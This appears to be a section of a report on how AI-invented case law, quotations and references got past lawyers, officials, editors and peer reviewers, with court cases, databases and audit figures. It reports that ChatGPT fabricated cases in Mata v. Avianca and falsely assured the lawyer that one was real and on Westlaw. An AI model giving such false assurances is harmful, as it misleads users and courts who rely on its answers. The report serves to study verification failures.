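The most helpful aids gave people a small amount of relevant evidence and left the judgment to them. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, neither search results alone nor two opposing arguments from the fact-checker made a clear difference. People did better when the software also saved them the work of finding the evidence by quoting the relevant passages from the web pages word for word.

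Showing possible answers can help too, as long as there is more than one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. When people saw the model's two leading answers, their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by 5 points on questions it had got wrong. The 5-point rise could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of harm.

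Some questions have no evidence that could settle them, such as Fok and Weld's example of whether a defendant will reoffend. An AI can list the factors behind its prediction, but nobody can look up the outcome in advance, so no passage or mark lets a person verify the prediction.

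## How did invented cases get past lawyers and into court?

Invented cases reached courts because lawyers signed documents without reading the cases they cited, often assuming a colleague had. At least one lawyer looked a case up, failed to find it and relied on it anyway. By 23 November 2026, a public database listed 2,334 court cases involving AI hallucinations, most of them from people without a lawyer.

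Case citations are among the easiest AI outputs to check. A US citation such as "925 F.3d 1339" gives the volume, series and page of a published collection of decisions, so anyone can enter it into a legal database and see within minutes whether the case exists. Some databases are expensive, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project. Lawyers also have a duty to check. Under Rule 11 of the US federal courts, anyone who signs a document certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their case.

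### Mata v. Avianca, step by step

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the documents that Schwartz wrote.

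Judge Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* describes how Schwartz did his research. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a kind of "super search engine". Its first answer cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made up cases. It gave him summaries and excerpts of them, but never a full decision.

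The lawyers then missed several chances to catch the error:

- On 1 March, LoDuca signed and filed the document. He had read it for style and grammar but hadn't looked at any of the cases.
- On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but didn't withdraw anything.
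- On 11 and 12 April, after his own search had failed, Castel ordered LoDuca to supply nine of the decisions.
- On 25 April, LoDuca filed excerpts of eight decisions that Schwartz had collected, and said he couldn't find the ninth. ChatGPT had invented six of the eight.
- On 4 May, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he shouldn't be punished. Three weeks later, Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT.

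Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in his firm's database but couldn't find a third, *Varghese*. Castel couldn't tell whether he searched for it before the first filing or only before the second. The failed search was evidence that the case was fake, but Schwartz testified that he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, and that he "just never thought it could be made up".

Reading the excerpts would also have raised doubts. *Varghese* begins as a claim over a man's death and then describes a man who sued because an airline refused to let him board. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

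Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. His firm subscribed to neither. It isn't clear that he relied on this answer as a check. His first statement to the court suggested that he had asked before one of the filings, but he later said that he had asked after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was invented. Castel treated these changing accounts as evidence of bad faith. If Schwartz asked before filing, he was checking one ChatGPT answer against another, like users who ask a chatbot whether it is sure.

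### How many cases have courts found?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he found little data on hallucinations in legal work. A month later, Willison (2025) reported that it contained 116 cases, 20 of them from that month. By the end of the year it contained 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal software company Vaquill and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, give the most recent totals.

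| Date | Cases listed worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases* |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

Of the 2,184 cases listed in October, 1,492 were from the United States. By one count, US decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Together, these decisions make up about 39% of the US cases.

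The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Part of this fall may disappear as Charlotin adds older cases. The database contained 712 cases in late December 2025, but the quarterly figures imply that it now lists about 944 from before 2026, so he seems to have added about 230 of them later. Late additions on that scale could cancel out the fall from 462 to 376. However, the database's growth has slowed from about five cases a day between May and October to three or four a day since, so the fall is probably at least partly real.

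### What the database cannot show

Charlotin's database includes a court case only if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and normally only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed or that lawyers withdrew before the judge wrote about them, so it can't show how often people check AI output or how often invented cases are detected.

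Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." There are few compared with the courts' workload. *Pro Se Automation* analysed about 4.6 million civil cases filed in US federal courts since 2005, or over 200,000 a year, not counting those brought by prisoners. But the share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases could still be high, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. Software for detecting AI-written text can't settle this. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which paraphrasing the text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%.

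The growth in cases since 2024 could come from more use of AI, more detection or both. AI use has increased. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and readers send Charlotin cases that he might otherwise miss. If courts caught 500 of 1,000 faulty filings one year and 800 of 1,000 the next, the number of recorded cases would rise by 60% with no increase in faulty filings.

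The records also contain some mistakes and judgment calls. A Charlotin listing from January 2026 seems to include the same Maryland decision twice, with the defendant's name spelled differently. It also includes a Kansas case where the court hadn't established that the brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's reference-checking software had found at least two. The software may well be right, in which case the court overlooked them.

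### Who files invented cases?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analyzed the US cases in the database up to early October 2025 and found that 160 involved people representing themselves and 114 involved lawyers or paralegals. Of the 50 most recent cases in the January 2026 listing, 30 involved people without a lawyer. The pattern seems similar in Britain, where the barrister Lee (2026) has counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

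People without a lawyer can use the same free tools as lawyers to check whether a case exists, but they may not know they need to, or be able to judge whether a real case supports their argument. More people are also representing themselves. According to *Pro Se Automation*, their share of US federal civil cases rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, after years at about 11%. Invented cases would therefore probably increase even if each person were as careful as before.

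Pfefferkorn found that about half of the 129 firms and public offices involved were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. Lawyers in small firms often have fewer colleagues to check their work and, like Schwartz, may have limited access to legal databases. Small and solo practices also dominate the US legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. Pfefferkorn didn't compare these shares with the share of all court documents that small firms file, so the analysis can't show that their lawyers are more careless.

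### Nobody looked

In a 2026 murder appeal, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer who had filed a document containing police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes the case as one of a growing number in which lawyers submitted AI-generated documents without vetting them. To catch this error, the lawyer needed to compare the testimony with the trial record, because searching for the cited cases wouldn't have exposed it.

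### Each lawyer relied on someone else

Several people can handle a document without any of them checking it. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc* (Kearney, 2026), a Pennsylvania federal judge describes a motion that a New York firm wrote for an online retailer. A new law clerk did the research with AI tools. The senior lawyer asked the clerk to "double confirm" the citations and accepted the clerk's assurance. She wasn't admitted to the Pennsylvania court, so a lawyer who was had to vouch for her. That lawyer signed the motion without reading the cases it cited.

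Kearney's staff found eight faulty citations. Some contained inaccurate quotations, and others were to cases that didn't support the argument or came from the wrong jurisdiction. The opposing lawyers had pointed out only one false quotation. That same day, the New York firm discovered that the clerk had secretly used AI in two other cases, but didn't connect this with the motion until the court demanded an explanation. Kearney held that a lawyer who signs a document can't delegate the duty to check it, so the clerk's assurance was no defence.

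In a similar Delaware federal case, the local lawyer accepted responsibility for a brief's false citations but said he had received it at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two.

An invented case can also spread from one document to the next. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* describes two invented cases that prosecutors in England included in their response to an appeal. A junior barrister repeated them in a second document, and nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to let the appeal go ahead. The barrister later questioned them internally, shortly before the other side did. According to the AI Incident Database, the Crown Prosecution Service blamed a reviewing lawyer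 for not checking adequately.

Opposing lawyers are a useful extra check because they have a strong reason to look for mistakes, but they are less useful if they don't check their own work either. Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* that a judge removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI.

### A search engine's answer taken for a source

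Lawyers can cite an invented case without opening a chatbot. In a High Court case in England, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), a senior prosecutor cited a precedent that didn't exist. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report that the Guardian understood the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. The two judges called the prosecutor's explanation of how she came to rely on the case "unsatisfactory".

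If the Guardian is right, she read the AI summary without opening a source, like most people in the browsing records who saw an AI Overview. Unlike her, most of them weren't going to present the result to a court. A case name in an AI answer may look like something the search engine found, but the model may have generated the name itself.

### Corrections that contained new errors

Lawyers who have just been caught citing fake cases have strong reason to check their next filing carefully, but some still don't. In June 2026, Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt reported that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had cited fake cases in a brief and then filed a corrected version that contained more fake cases.

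In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer cited real cases for law they did not contain. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, describes how he filed a correction the day after his opponents reported invented quotations. He removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements. One of them cited a real decision for the principle that people who manage assets for organisations almost always share those organisations' financial interests. The decision concerned the use of company money for personal benefit and did not state that principle. The lawyer insisted that the cited cases "are real", but a search can confirm that a case exists without showing what the court decided, so someone has to read the decision.

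Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of the AI search tool he had used for the brief. He had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court fined him but not the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

Some lawyers do correct their mistakes properly. In August 2026, a federal judge in Delaware decided not to punish a lawyer who had filed AI-written arguments without properly reviewing them (Choe-Groves, 2026). She considered his account of what had happened and his understanding of its seriousness, and contrasted his conduct with Schwartz's silence about the missing *Varghese* decision.

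### How lawyers explain the missing check

Lawyers often blame a lack of time. The senior lawyer in the Lifetime Well case said she had only three business days to file the motion, including Halloween and Election Day, while looking after her family. Pfefferkorn cites reporting by the news site 404 Media in which lawyers described heavy caseloads, health problems, and trouble knowing how far to trust colleagues and support staff.

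These pressures explain some failures better than others. If looking up a case takes three minutes, a lawyer can confirm in an hour that 20 cases exist, but reading all 20 may take a day or more. A tight deadline could explain why someone misses a subtle misstatement, but it's a weak excuse for citing a case that doesn't exist.

Others say they didn't know that AI could invent cases. This was more believable in early 2023, when Schwartz said it, although Castel doubted that he could still have been unaware after Avianca and the court had both failed to find the cases. The Delaware lawyer who led his firm's work on AI couldn't credibly say the same. Knowing about the risk doesn't ensure that people check. The software developers who knew about security problems also approved actions without close review.

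A third explanation is that somebody filed the wrong draft. Two lawyers for Mike Lindell, the head of the bedding company MyPillow, gave this explanation after citing cases that didn't exist. According to the ABA Journal, the judge replied that they hadn't explained how the errors could have got into a draft without AI or "gross carelessness". Brinsa describes a US government lawyer who gave the same explanation without mentioning that the errors came from an AI tool. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court.

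Lawyers give most of these explanations while trying to avoid punishment, so the explanations are poor evidence of how often each cause occurs. An explanation is more reliable when it goes against the lawyer's interests, as when LoDuca admitted that he had read none of the cases.

### Are specialist legal tools safer?

Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. This should reduce invention but doesn't prevent it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, including products from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

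At those rates, a lawyer who asked five questions would have had a 61% to 86% chance of getting at least one answer with a hallucination, if the errors were independent. The study tested older systems, and current ones may be considerably better. The rates don't measure how many invented cases reach court, because a lawyer who opens the cited decisions can catch the errors.

Specialist tools appear in the court records. The law clerk in the Lifetime Well case had used two AI products from LexisNexis. Pfefferkorn analysed 114 cases involving lawyers, and the tool was identified in only 34. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those 34, Westlaw's AI tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. These figures don't show which tool is safest, because nobody knows how many lawyers used each one without incident. A familiar legal brand may also make lawyers less likely to check, but the court records can't show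 whether it does.

### Invented cases in judges' own orders

Judges make these mistakes too. The January 2026 listing names a judge as the AI user in a case from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, in India, and counts four fabricated cases. Such errors may do more harm than those in a lawyer's brief, because a judge's order decides the dispute and other courts may follow its reasoning. The losing side may have to appeal to get the error corrected.

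An invented case can enter court records even when everybody knows it is fake. Castel attached the *Varghese* text to his order as an appendix, so a search for the name may now lead to a real court document. A lawyer who gets a result for a case name therefore still has to open it to check that the case is real. The lawyers who represented Schwartz and his firm at the sanctions stage accidentally listed three of the fake cases among the authorities for their own brief, though they caught the mistake themselves.

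### When it is unclear whether AI was involved

A false citation doesn't prove that somebody used AI. People also misremember names, copy other people's mistakes and mix up their notes. *State v. Smith*, a Nebraska case from late 2026, involved fictitious citations. The lawyer expressly denied using generative AI to write the passage, and the court didn't establish that AI was responsible. According to Newsroom America, a database of AI failures included the case anyway.

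The lawyer's denial may be false, since others have hidden their use of AI. Or he may not have used AI himself but copied the citations from someone who did. AI-detection software is unlikely to settle such disputes. In the Lifetime Well case, the senior lawyer said that two detectors had rated the clerk's explanations of the citations "100%" AI-generated, but Georgetown Law points out that such tools often wrongly flag human writing.

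Courts often infer from the errors that AI was involved. In 42 of the 50 most recent cases in the January 2026 listing, the entry for the AI tool is "Implied". Many of these inferences are probably correct, because a realistic citation to a case that never existed is a typical language model error. But the database's totals include some cases in which nobody has confirmed that AI was the cause.

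## How did invented sources get into official reports, journalism and scholarship?

Invented sources were published because writers, editors, officials and reviewers rarely looked up references and often assumed that somebody else had. In the best-documented government cases, reporters, academics and opposing lawyers found the invented sources within weeks of publication. Audits of recent computing conferences found invented references in roughly 1% to 2% of papers.

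### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025, a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a 73-page report on chronic illness in children. Kennedy said it used "gold-standard" science. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* showed that seven of the report's sources appeared to be invented.

The reporters from NOTUS, a Washington news site, ran checks that anyone could have run. They looked for each study in the journal issue where it had supposedly appeared, tried its link, searched for its exact title and asked the named authors about it. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them that neither she nor her colleagues had written the paper on teenagers' mental health that listed her as first author. When the reporters searched Google for the title of a study on asthma drugs, the only result was the commission's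 report.

According to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*, the reporters spent five days on the report's 522 citations. Even if two of them worked full time, that is only about two weeks of work for one person.

Some of the commission's errors couldn't be found by looking up titles, only by reading the cited studies or asking the people who wrote them. The commission cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy alone works at least as well as medication, but one of the review's statisticians told NOTUS that it hadn't covered therapy. The commission also cited a study of college students in a section on children's sleep.

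The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" for the errors and declined to say whether AI was involved, according to *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025). Experts quoted by the fact-checking site PolitiFact considered the errors typical of AI, according to *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025).

The White House published a corrected version on the day the story broke. It replaced two of the invented studies with real ones by the same authors and the other five with completely different references. Tuquero found that the new version also presented some findings differently, but a health department spokesperson said the substance was unchanged. If officials can replace a claim's source within a day and keep the claim, the original source probably wasn't why they made it. NOTUS later reported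 new errors in the corrected version.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system it uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report in July 2025. The department was paying for an independent check of its system, so it had some reason to expect that Deloitte had checked the report's references.

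Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, told journalists that the report was "full of fabricated references", according to Fortune (2025). A journalist then sent examples to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which later released letters and emails that show how convincing some of them were. Deloitte had cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. Crawford confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the rule of law. Deloitte had also given the wrong title for a real article on welfare and used it to support a point about software design. The report also included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

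Deloitte didn't at first tell its client, Australia's employment department, that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. The department had agreed to specific AI tools for analysing computer code. In September, Deloitte told the finance department about the other uses and said they had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte's staff had apologised to it only for badly transcribed references.

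Nobody may have checked the completed citations because completing them sounds like clerical work. But a language model that has to supply a missing volume number, page or title can easily invent a plausible one, and someone who asked for tidier footnotes may not expect them to contain new facts.

The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587, a little over a fifth of the roughly A$440,000 contract, and Deloitte had to pay a partial refund. Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a review that corrected the references and the court summary but left the findings unchanged. Deloitte also added a note about AI to the report's account of its methods. Deloitte said the note covered the approved tool for technical work, which was not the use of AI it had blamed for the false citations.

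In November, Fortune (2025) reported that another Deloitte report, which cost a government in Canada more than a million dollars, contained fabricated research.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) recounts that the news outlet News24 discovered that several academic journals in the draft's reference list were "completely fictitious". The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, after an internal inquiry confirmed the finding.

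The draft had passed through Malatsi's department and the Cabinet. The headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, comes from Malatsi's own account of what went wrong. People who approve a policy usually concentrate on what it proposes, and can easily assume that checking the references is someone else's job. ITWeb describes the references as AI hallucinations, while the minister called them "fictitious sources" in his first statement, quoted in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

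Unlike the White House and Deloitte, Malatsi said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the credibility of the whole draft. The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reports that Malatsi promised a new draft by March 2027, so the invented references have delayed the policy by almost a year. However, the public consultation worked, because an outsider found the problem before the draft took effect.

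### The US teen pregnancy programme

In June 2026, Kennedy's Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the funding rules for a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy. It required applicants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works, and claimed that girls who learn it are much more likely to remain abstinent. Two counties and two sex education and family planning organisations sued. In a brief for some of the plaintiffs, Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, argued that HHS had supported this claim by citing several articles that didn't seem to exist.

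One of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Kate Talmor, had looked up the references. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) lists what she found:

- Two of the seven articles appeared to be completely made up.
- Three had real authors but had never appeared in the journals that HHS named. The authors had published work with similar titles elsewhere, but it didn't support HHS's claims. One of the real articles was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners.
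- The plaintiffs didn't challenge the other two.

Crosscheck treats all five faulty references as nonexistent, but three may be garbled references to real articles. That would still be a serious failure, because anyone who had read the articles would have seen they were about something else.

In August, federal judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new policy. Public Citizen's *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* quotes his remark that the notices cited studies that "appear either not to exist" or not to support the claims, which he called a hallmark of AI-generated citations. He inferred the use of AI from these errors. The references were only a small part of the case, and he blocked the policy mainly because HHS had probably imposed conditions that Congress didn't intend or that the department hadn't properly explained.

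The formal order, *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026), granted only part of what the plaintiffs had asked for. HealthDay points out that the ruling doesn't decide who will win the case. HHS had cancelled nearly all the existing grants three days after it announced the new rules. K-12 Dive reports that Cooper didn't restore them because he doubted he had the power to.

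Crosscheck notes that the false references appeared exactly where HHS needed evidence. By law, three-quarters of the programme's money must go to methods that rigorous studies have shown to work, but HHS acknowledged that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy. When someone asks a language model for studies supporting a claim that has few or none, the model is more likely to invent them. The lack of evidence should have made officials more suspicious of the references they got.

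Kennedy's department had had similar problems before. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) describes both the "Make America Healthy Again" report and a 2025 document on COVID vaccines, in which the department cited unpublished studies and misrepresented others.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

| Document | Who found the problem | Was AI involved? | What followed |
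|---|---|---|---|
| "Make America Healthy Again" report | Reporters | Experts inferred it; the White House declined to comment | Corrected within a day; claims largely kept |
| Deloitte's Australian report | A welfare law academic | Deloitte admitted it | Partial refund; findings kept |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | Reporters | The press attributed the errors to it | Withdrawn; new draft due in March 2027 |
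| US teen pregnancy rules | A lawyer for the plaintiffs | The judge inferred it | Court blocked the rules for now |

In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* that KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises on AI, had published a report on AI that was full of hallucinations. The article also included a warning from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting invented citations, that such citations are on the rise.

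In each of the four cases in the table, somebody outside the organisation had a reason to check the sources. The American report was politically controversial, Rudge knew the literature that Deloitte cited, and Talmor was trying to win a lawsuit. A report on road drainage that nobody opposes could contain just as many invented sources without anyone noticing. These cases therefore can't show what share of official reports contains invented sources, or whether governments do worse than companies. Someone would have to check a random sample of reports to find out.

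### Newspapers, syndication and freelance writers

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and an edition of the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books didn't exist. The list credited most of the invented books to well-known novelists, such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. It came from King Features, a company that sells ready-made articles and supplements to newspapers. The freelance writer who put it together told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI and, unlike on other occasions, hadn't checked the results.

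Anyone with a library catalogue could have checked 15 titles in about 15 minutes. The newspapers had bought finished pages from King Features, an established supplier, and the Sun-Times said its newsroom hadn't reviewed them. King Features had a writer whose job included getting the facts right. Each company had a reason to think the pages were already accurate, but the writer, the only person clearly responsible for looking up the books, hadn't done it.

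Syndication saves money because one set of writers and editors serves many newspapers. Newspapers would lose part of that saving if each one checked the pages again, so it makes sense for the supplier to check them. But if the supplier doesn't, the same mistake reaches every customer. King Features stopped working with the writer, and the Sun-Times removed the supplement from its digital edition.

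Freelance work creates a similar gap, because an editor may never have met the writer. In August 2025, Wired and Business Insider removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", who was probably not a real person. Blanchard's article for Wired, about couples who marry inside video games, quoted people whom nobody could trace. Wired admitted that it had published the article without a proper fact-check or a final edit by a senior editor. It had run the text through AI-detection software, which classified it as human-written. Even a correct result wouldn't have shown whether the people quoted existed. An editor could have checked that by trying to phone them. The deception was discovered after another editor, Jacob Furedi, received a pitch from Blanchard about a town in Colorado that he couldn't find on any map.

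Staff journalists have made similar mistakes. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article that attributed invented quotations to the software developer Scott Shambaugh, who noticed them himself. The reporter had used AI tools while collecting quotations from Shambaugh's blog, and the tools had produced sentences that Shambaugh never wrote. In March, the European newspaper group Mediahuis suspended a senior journalist after the Dutch newspaper NRC found invented quotations in his newsletter. He had relied on AI summaries without checking that the quotations in them were genuine.

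A false quotation is harder for an editor to catch than an invented book. Editors can look up a book's title, but they usually trust the reporter to have copied a quotation correctly. An AI summary may put quotation marks around paraphrases and mix them with real sentences. The person quoted can spot the error immediately, but only once the article is published and they read it.

That safeguard fails if the quoted person doesn't exist. In two months of 2026, News-USA Today, a site unrelated to the newspaper USA Today, quoted five invented employees of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In a post that Techdirt republished, the EFF says the site didn't answer its messages and then published a story quoting an executive director who doesn't exist either. The EFF suspects, but hasn't shown, that the site used AI. Ars Technica and Wired withdrew their articles, and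 they had reputations to protect. A site that depends on cheap articles and has few regular readers loses much less when someone exposes its mistakes.

### How often do research papers cite works that don't exist?

The evidence from scholarship is better, because researchers can examine every paper from a conference instead of waiting for someone to complain. Four audits published in 2026 looked at computing research.

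*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covered six language technology conferences that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its branches held in 2024 and 2025. Software extracted the references from 17,842 papers and compared the cited titles with a database, allowing for small differences in spelling. The researchers then searched by hand for every title without a match, and counted a reference as invented if they couldn't identify the work.

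*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) used data from GPTZero, which had scanned most of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. GPTZero's software flagged references it couldn't find on the web or in academic databases, and the company's staff examined each one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) used an automated search and cautious manual checks to look for invented references in computing education research. It found 30 in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them from one conference, SIGCSE TS 2026.

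| Papers examined | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 17,842 from ACL conferences, 2024–25 | about 1.7% (300 papers) |
| 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% (53 papers) |
| SIGCSE TS 2026 | 2.3% |

About half of the affected ACL papers came from EMNLP 2025, the last of the six conferences. They made up about 3.6% of its 4,167 papers, so the problem seems to have grown quickly. *Testing Our Foundations* also describes it as small but growing.

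The share of references that are invented is much lower than the share of papers that contain one. GPTZero found 100 invented references in NeurIPS papers. If each paper had 50 references, those 100 would be about 0.04% of all references. The fourth audit, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), found that about 0.14% of the references in 50 survey articles about language models were fabricated. Most were in a few articles. If they had been spread at random, about 7% of articles with 50 references would have contained at least one.

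These rates cover only accepted papers in a field whose authors probably use language models more than most, so they are weak evidence about history or medicine. GPTZero also profits from concern about invented citations, but others can check its findings by looking up the references it listed.

### How auditors tell an invention from a typing error

A reference with a misspelled author's name or the wrong year is careless, but a reader can usually still find the work. To check whether a reference is invented, an auditor searches for the title, opens the journal at the stated volume and pages, tries any digital identifier, and looks through the named authors' publications. If nothing matches, the work probably doesn't exist. That conclusion is much more certain if a named author denies having written it, as Keyes did.

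Some references are hard to classify as either mistakes or inventions. Deloitte's reference to the welfare article had the right author, journal and year but the wrong title, so a reader could identify the real article. The three articles that HHS attributed to the wrong journals had real authors and nearly correct titles. An auditor could count such references as serious mistakes or as inventions that happen to resemble real work. Audits that classify them differently will find different rates of invented references, even in the same papers.

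The difficulty is greatest when invented references are rare. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 references, 14 of them invented. It catches all 14 but also flags 1% of the genuine ones. Only 12% of the roughly 114 flagged references would be invented. A researcher who counted every flag would conclude that invented references were about eight times as common as they are.

The first version of the fourth audit similarly reported that 17% of references in the survey articles were false, more than 100 times the corrected figure. The error came from how the researchers had extracted and classified the references. For the second version, they read the references from the articles' source files. Most of the suspicious references in *Testing Our Foundations* also turned out to be acceptable variants, database mismatches or ordinary mistakes. The reference checkers that Badalova and Mayr tested had the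 same weakness, so a high rate reported by software deserves little trust until people have looked up the flagged references.

### Why peer reviewers seldom look references up

Conferences and journals normally ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, three to five experts reviewed each of the 53 NeurIPS papers with invented references, and the conference still accepted them.

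The reviewers had little reason to check the references. Their main task is to judge whether the methods are sound and the results are new, and they usually do it unpaid, alongside their own research. If each paper had 50 references and a reviewer spent one minute looking up each, it would take 76 hours and about 91 papers to find one paper with an invented reference, at the rate GPTZero found. Most of the benefit would go to the conference and its readers. Several people review each paper, so each can hope that another will check, or that the authors already have.

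Expertise helps less than one might expect. A reviewer knows the most important works in the field and would probably notice if one of them had the wrong author, but nobody knows every minor paper. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* points out that invented references tend to look right to both readers and simple software. A reviewer who sees an unfamiliar title by a familiar author may just assume they missed that paper.

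A conference can do this check with far less work than its reviewers can. Software could search for every title once, and one person could examine the references it failed to find. At NeurIPS, one complete check would replace four partial checks by busy experts.

### Citation errors before AI

Researchers cited works they hadn't read long before they had language models. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how often this happens, using a famous physics paper with about 4,300 citations. They found 196 citations with misprints, such as a wrong page number, but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. Scientists are unlikely to make the same typing error independently, so most of the 196 citations were probably copied from someone else's reference list. The 45 different misprints are 23% of the 196, and from this ratio Simkin and Roychowdhury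 concluded that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read the original.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because someone can read a paper and still copy the reference from another list to save typing. But the repeated misprints show that many authors didn't compare the reference with the paper, which is the same check that Deloitte and HHS failed to make.

Authors also often misreport their sources. Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined studies in which researchers compared statements in medical articles with the works cited for them. About a quarter of the statements misreported the source, and about 12% were seriously wrong. In a larger 2025 update, they put the total at about 17%. Even 17% is roughly 100 times the rate of invented references in the survey articles on language models. The comparison is rough because the fields and methods differ, but a reader who checks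 a citation is still much more likely to find that the source was misreported than that it doesn't exist.

References to works that don't exist are not entirely new. The publisher Elsevier once showed authors how to format references with a sample that cited a made-up article, "The art of writing a scientific article". Almost 400 published papers cited it, apparently because their authors had left the sample in the template or copied it without checking it.

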